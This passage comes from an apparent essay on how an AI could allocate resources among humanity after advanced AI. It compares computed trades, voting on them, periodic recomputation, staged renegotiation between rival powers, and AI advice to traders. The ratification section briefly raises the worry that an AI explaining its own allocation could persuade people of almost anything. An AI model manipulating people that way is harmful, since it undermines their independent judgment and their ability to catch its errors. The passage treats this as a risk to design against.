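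Goldstein and Salib are not very worried about lock-in, partly because the standard argument for worrying about it requires an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and no such institution has ever existed. A host strong enough to enforce every property title against everyone would have that dominance, at least militarily. Forethought thinks the lock-in from its nightwatchmen may be close to the minimum needed to avoid catastrophe.

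Yudkowsky's objection to starting from individual shares applies to both designs. He compares the move from collective to individual choice to a one-way hatch. People who decide together can later agree to go their separate ways, but people who start as separate owners have no way to redesign the rules that divide them. The programmers would therefore have to get those rules right on the first try, including who counts as an individual, unless they gave people a collective power to amend them. Yudkowsky warns, though, that a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise on removing it. He also concedes that if libertarians are right, a procedure that lets a majority coerce anyone is itself the mistake.

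Even with a good amendment procedure, finished trades create owners who will resist changes. After the pricing error in the earlier example, each Ana had 0.604 instead of 0.574. If there are as many Anas as Bens and everyone votes in their own interest, a vote on returning the wealth would tie. The Anas could also point out that they had done nothing wrong. A host that allowed perpetual contracts and later regretted it would face the same opposition from everyone who had bought one, and from people who had since come to depend on them.

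Hosted exchange is easiest to correct at the beginning, when people have traded little. If owners permanently commit 5% of the remaining resources each year, about 60% will still be uncommitted after ten years, but less than 1% after a century. Limits on early sales would slow this decline. Computed trade in its pure form has no such early period, because everyone becomes an owner on the same day and then has something to defend.

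### Ratifying a computed trade

Ratification adds a veto to a computed trade, but the designers have to decide who holds it. If everyone must agree, any one of eight billion people can block the trade. A majority vote avoids this but forces the trade on people who voted against it, so a mistake by the majority affects them too.

For private goods, each person can decide for herself whether to accept the trade. Some will choose wrongly, but they won't all be stuck with the same mistake. Anyone who refuses keeps her equal share, and the AI recalculates the trade for the others. In a large population, a few refusals hardly change the prices. An Ana who wrongly refuses a good trade gets 0.500 instead of 0.574, and one who accepts a bundle chosen for Ben's tastes gets 0.336 instead of 0.500.

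Individual refusal doesn't work for shared goods, because it brings back free riding. The AI could put the shared goods to a collective vote and let people decide about the rest individually. Only a majority could then reject the worst mistakes about shared goods, but the AI would keep most of the computed trade's advantage in funding those goods.

People also need to understand what they are voting on. Nobody could read an allocation of billions of galaxies, but Ana could look at her own bundle and ask for explanations. If the AI that computed the trade also writes the explanations, it may be able to persuade her of almost anything. Yudkowsky thought the extrapolated volition should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies rather than learn to consult it. That may be good for their independence, but they would have little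 basis for voting.

If people must ratify each trade, they might also reject many of the trades that make idealized preferences attractive. Goldstein and Salib discuss an AI that reflects on humanity's behalf and may propose its conclusions but not impose them. They suspect that such an AI would have little effect, because it might not persuade people of ideas very different from their own. People would mostly ratify trades that they already find sensible. These could include complicated swaps among thousands of owners, which a market would probably miss, but probably not trades that only a much wiser Ana would want.

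### Recomputing the trade

An AI that recomputes the trade every fifty years can use what people have learned since the last computation. This helps correct a wrong model of someone's preferences but not a bad idealization procedure, because the AI would apply the same procedure again and might become more confident as people adjusted to its earlier results. The procedure can be corrected only if someone outside the calculation is able to change it.

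If each recomputation starts from a fresh equal split, people have little reason to save. Suppose everyone has 100 units to spend over two periods, values both periods equally and has logarithmic utility. If people keep what they save, each spends 50 units now and 50 later. If the AI instead pools everyone's savings before the second period and divides them equally, each person in a group of two gets back only half of what she saves, so each saves about 33 units. In a group of 99, each saves only 1. In a population of billions, people would use up almost everything before the new split, leaving the AI almost nothing with which to correct the old allocation.

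Starting from current holdings avoids this waste, because savers keep what they saved. But if an earlier mistake moved wealth to the wrong people, they keep it too. The designers could compromise by redistributing only a steady income, such as sunlight collected each year, and leaving savings alone. Feeding America similarly redistributes shares every night, which works because more food arrives the next day. Nightly redistribution would not work for a stock of fuel that people can burn only once.

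If people know when the AI will next read their preferences and recompute, they also have a reason to change those preferences beforehand. If all the Anas lower their number from 0.8 to 0.7 before a fresh split and later return to their old tastes, both prices become 1. Each Ana gets 0.7 of the near resources and 0.3 of the distant ones, worth 0.591 to her by her old tastes instead of 0.574. The value of each Ben's bundle falls from 0.568 to 0.543. A single Ana couldn't gain this way, because she would get a worse bundle without moving the prices, but a church or political party might organize a million of them.

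The AI could use people's preferences from randomly chosen dates or over a long period, so that people would gain less by changing them briefly. Yudkowsky hoped that his own details would affect the extrapolation, but in a way he couldn't understand well enough to be tempted to manipulate his "vote". Such secrecy makes manipulation harder, but it also makes it harder for Ana to discover that the AI has misread her.

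### Renegotiating in stages

Rival powers could divide only the resources they expect to use soon and negotiate again later. Forethought sees this as a way to limit the damage from a bad agreement, especially when the parties don't know how their own values will change or how far to trust their AI advisers. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought suggests this may have made the treaty possible.

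An expiring agreement also gives the parties a reason to compete for a stronger position before it ends. In the earlier example, where either the United States or China would win nearly all of 10,000 units, both countries prefer an even split only if each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. If an agreement expired when the United States had a 95% chance, the United States would demand at least 6,310 units. Both countries could foresee this and might start preparing long before the agreement expired.

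Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in proportion, so that neither could win by breaking the agreement once, and each could punish small violations by the other. Each would have to see what the other is building, which may be impossible if the decisive technology is easy to hide. The parties could instead make the shares permanent and renegotiate only the rules for using them. They would then have less to gain by racing, but they could no longer correct a mistake in the shares.

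### A computed opening or computed advice

The AI could use the calculation once to set the opening allocation and then let people trade. People would get many of the gains from trade on the first day, and could later trade to fix most misallocations caused by errors in the AI's model of them. The choice of opening units would also matter. The Georgia lotteries left farms the wrong size for generations, and an AI could spare people much of this trouble by giving them whole stars near one another rather than scattered fractions.

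Such a market would also bring back the problems of real exchange. People could sell too early, or make threats that the AI had excluded from its calculation. The owner of land that the AI had assigned to an animal sanctuary might sell it for another use, so shared projects would need a trustee who couldn't sell. And because the opening allocation uses idealized preferences, many people might immediately trade back towards what they want now. This would be useful if the AI had misjudged them, but it would undo the benefit if the AI had been right.

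Mistakes are even easier to correct when an AI advises real traders. The AI works out trades that Ana might want on reflection, explains them, and leaves her to accept or refuse each one. She can start with small trades and see whether she still likes the results. If the AI's method is bad, people who ignore its advice will be unaffected, and anyone who takes the advice can compare results with them.

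That comparison disappears if nearly everyone accepts whatever the same AI recommends. The designers could then learn little from people's signatures about whether the advice was good, and a single error could spread to billions of people before anyone noticed. The host could reduce this risk by letting people choose among advisers built by different groups. It could also try new kinds of advice on a few volunteers first, though somebody would still have to wait long enough to see how they fared.
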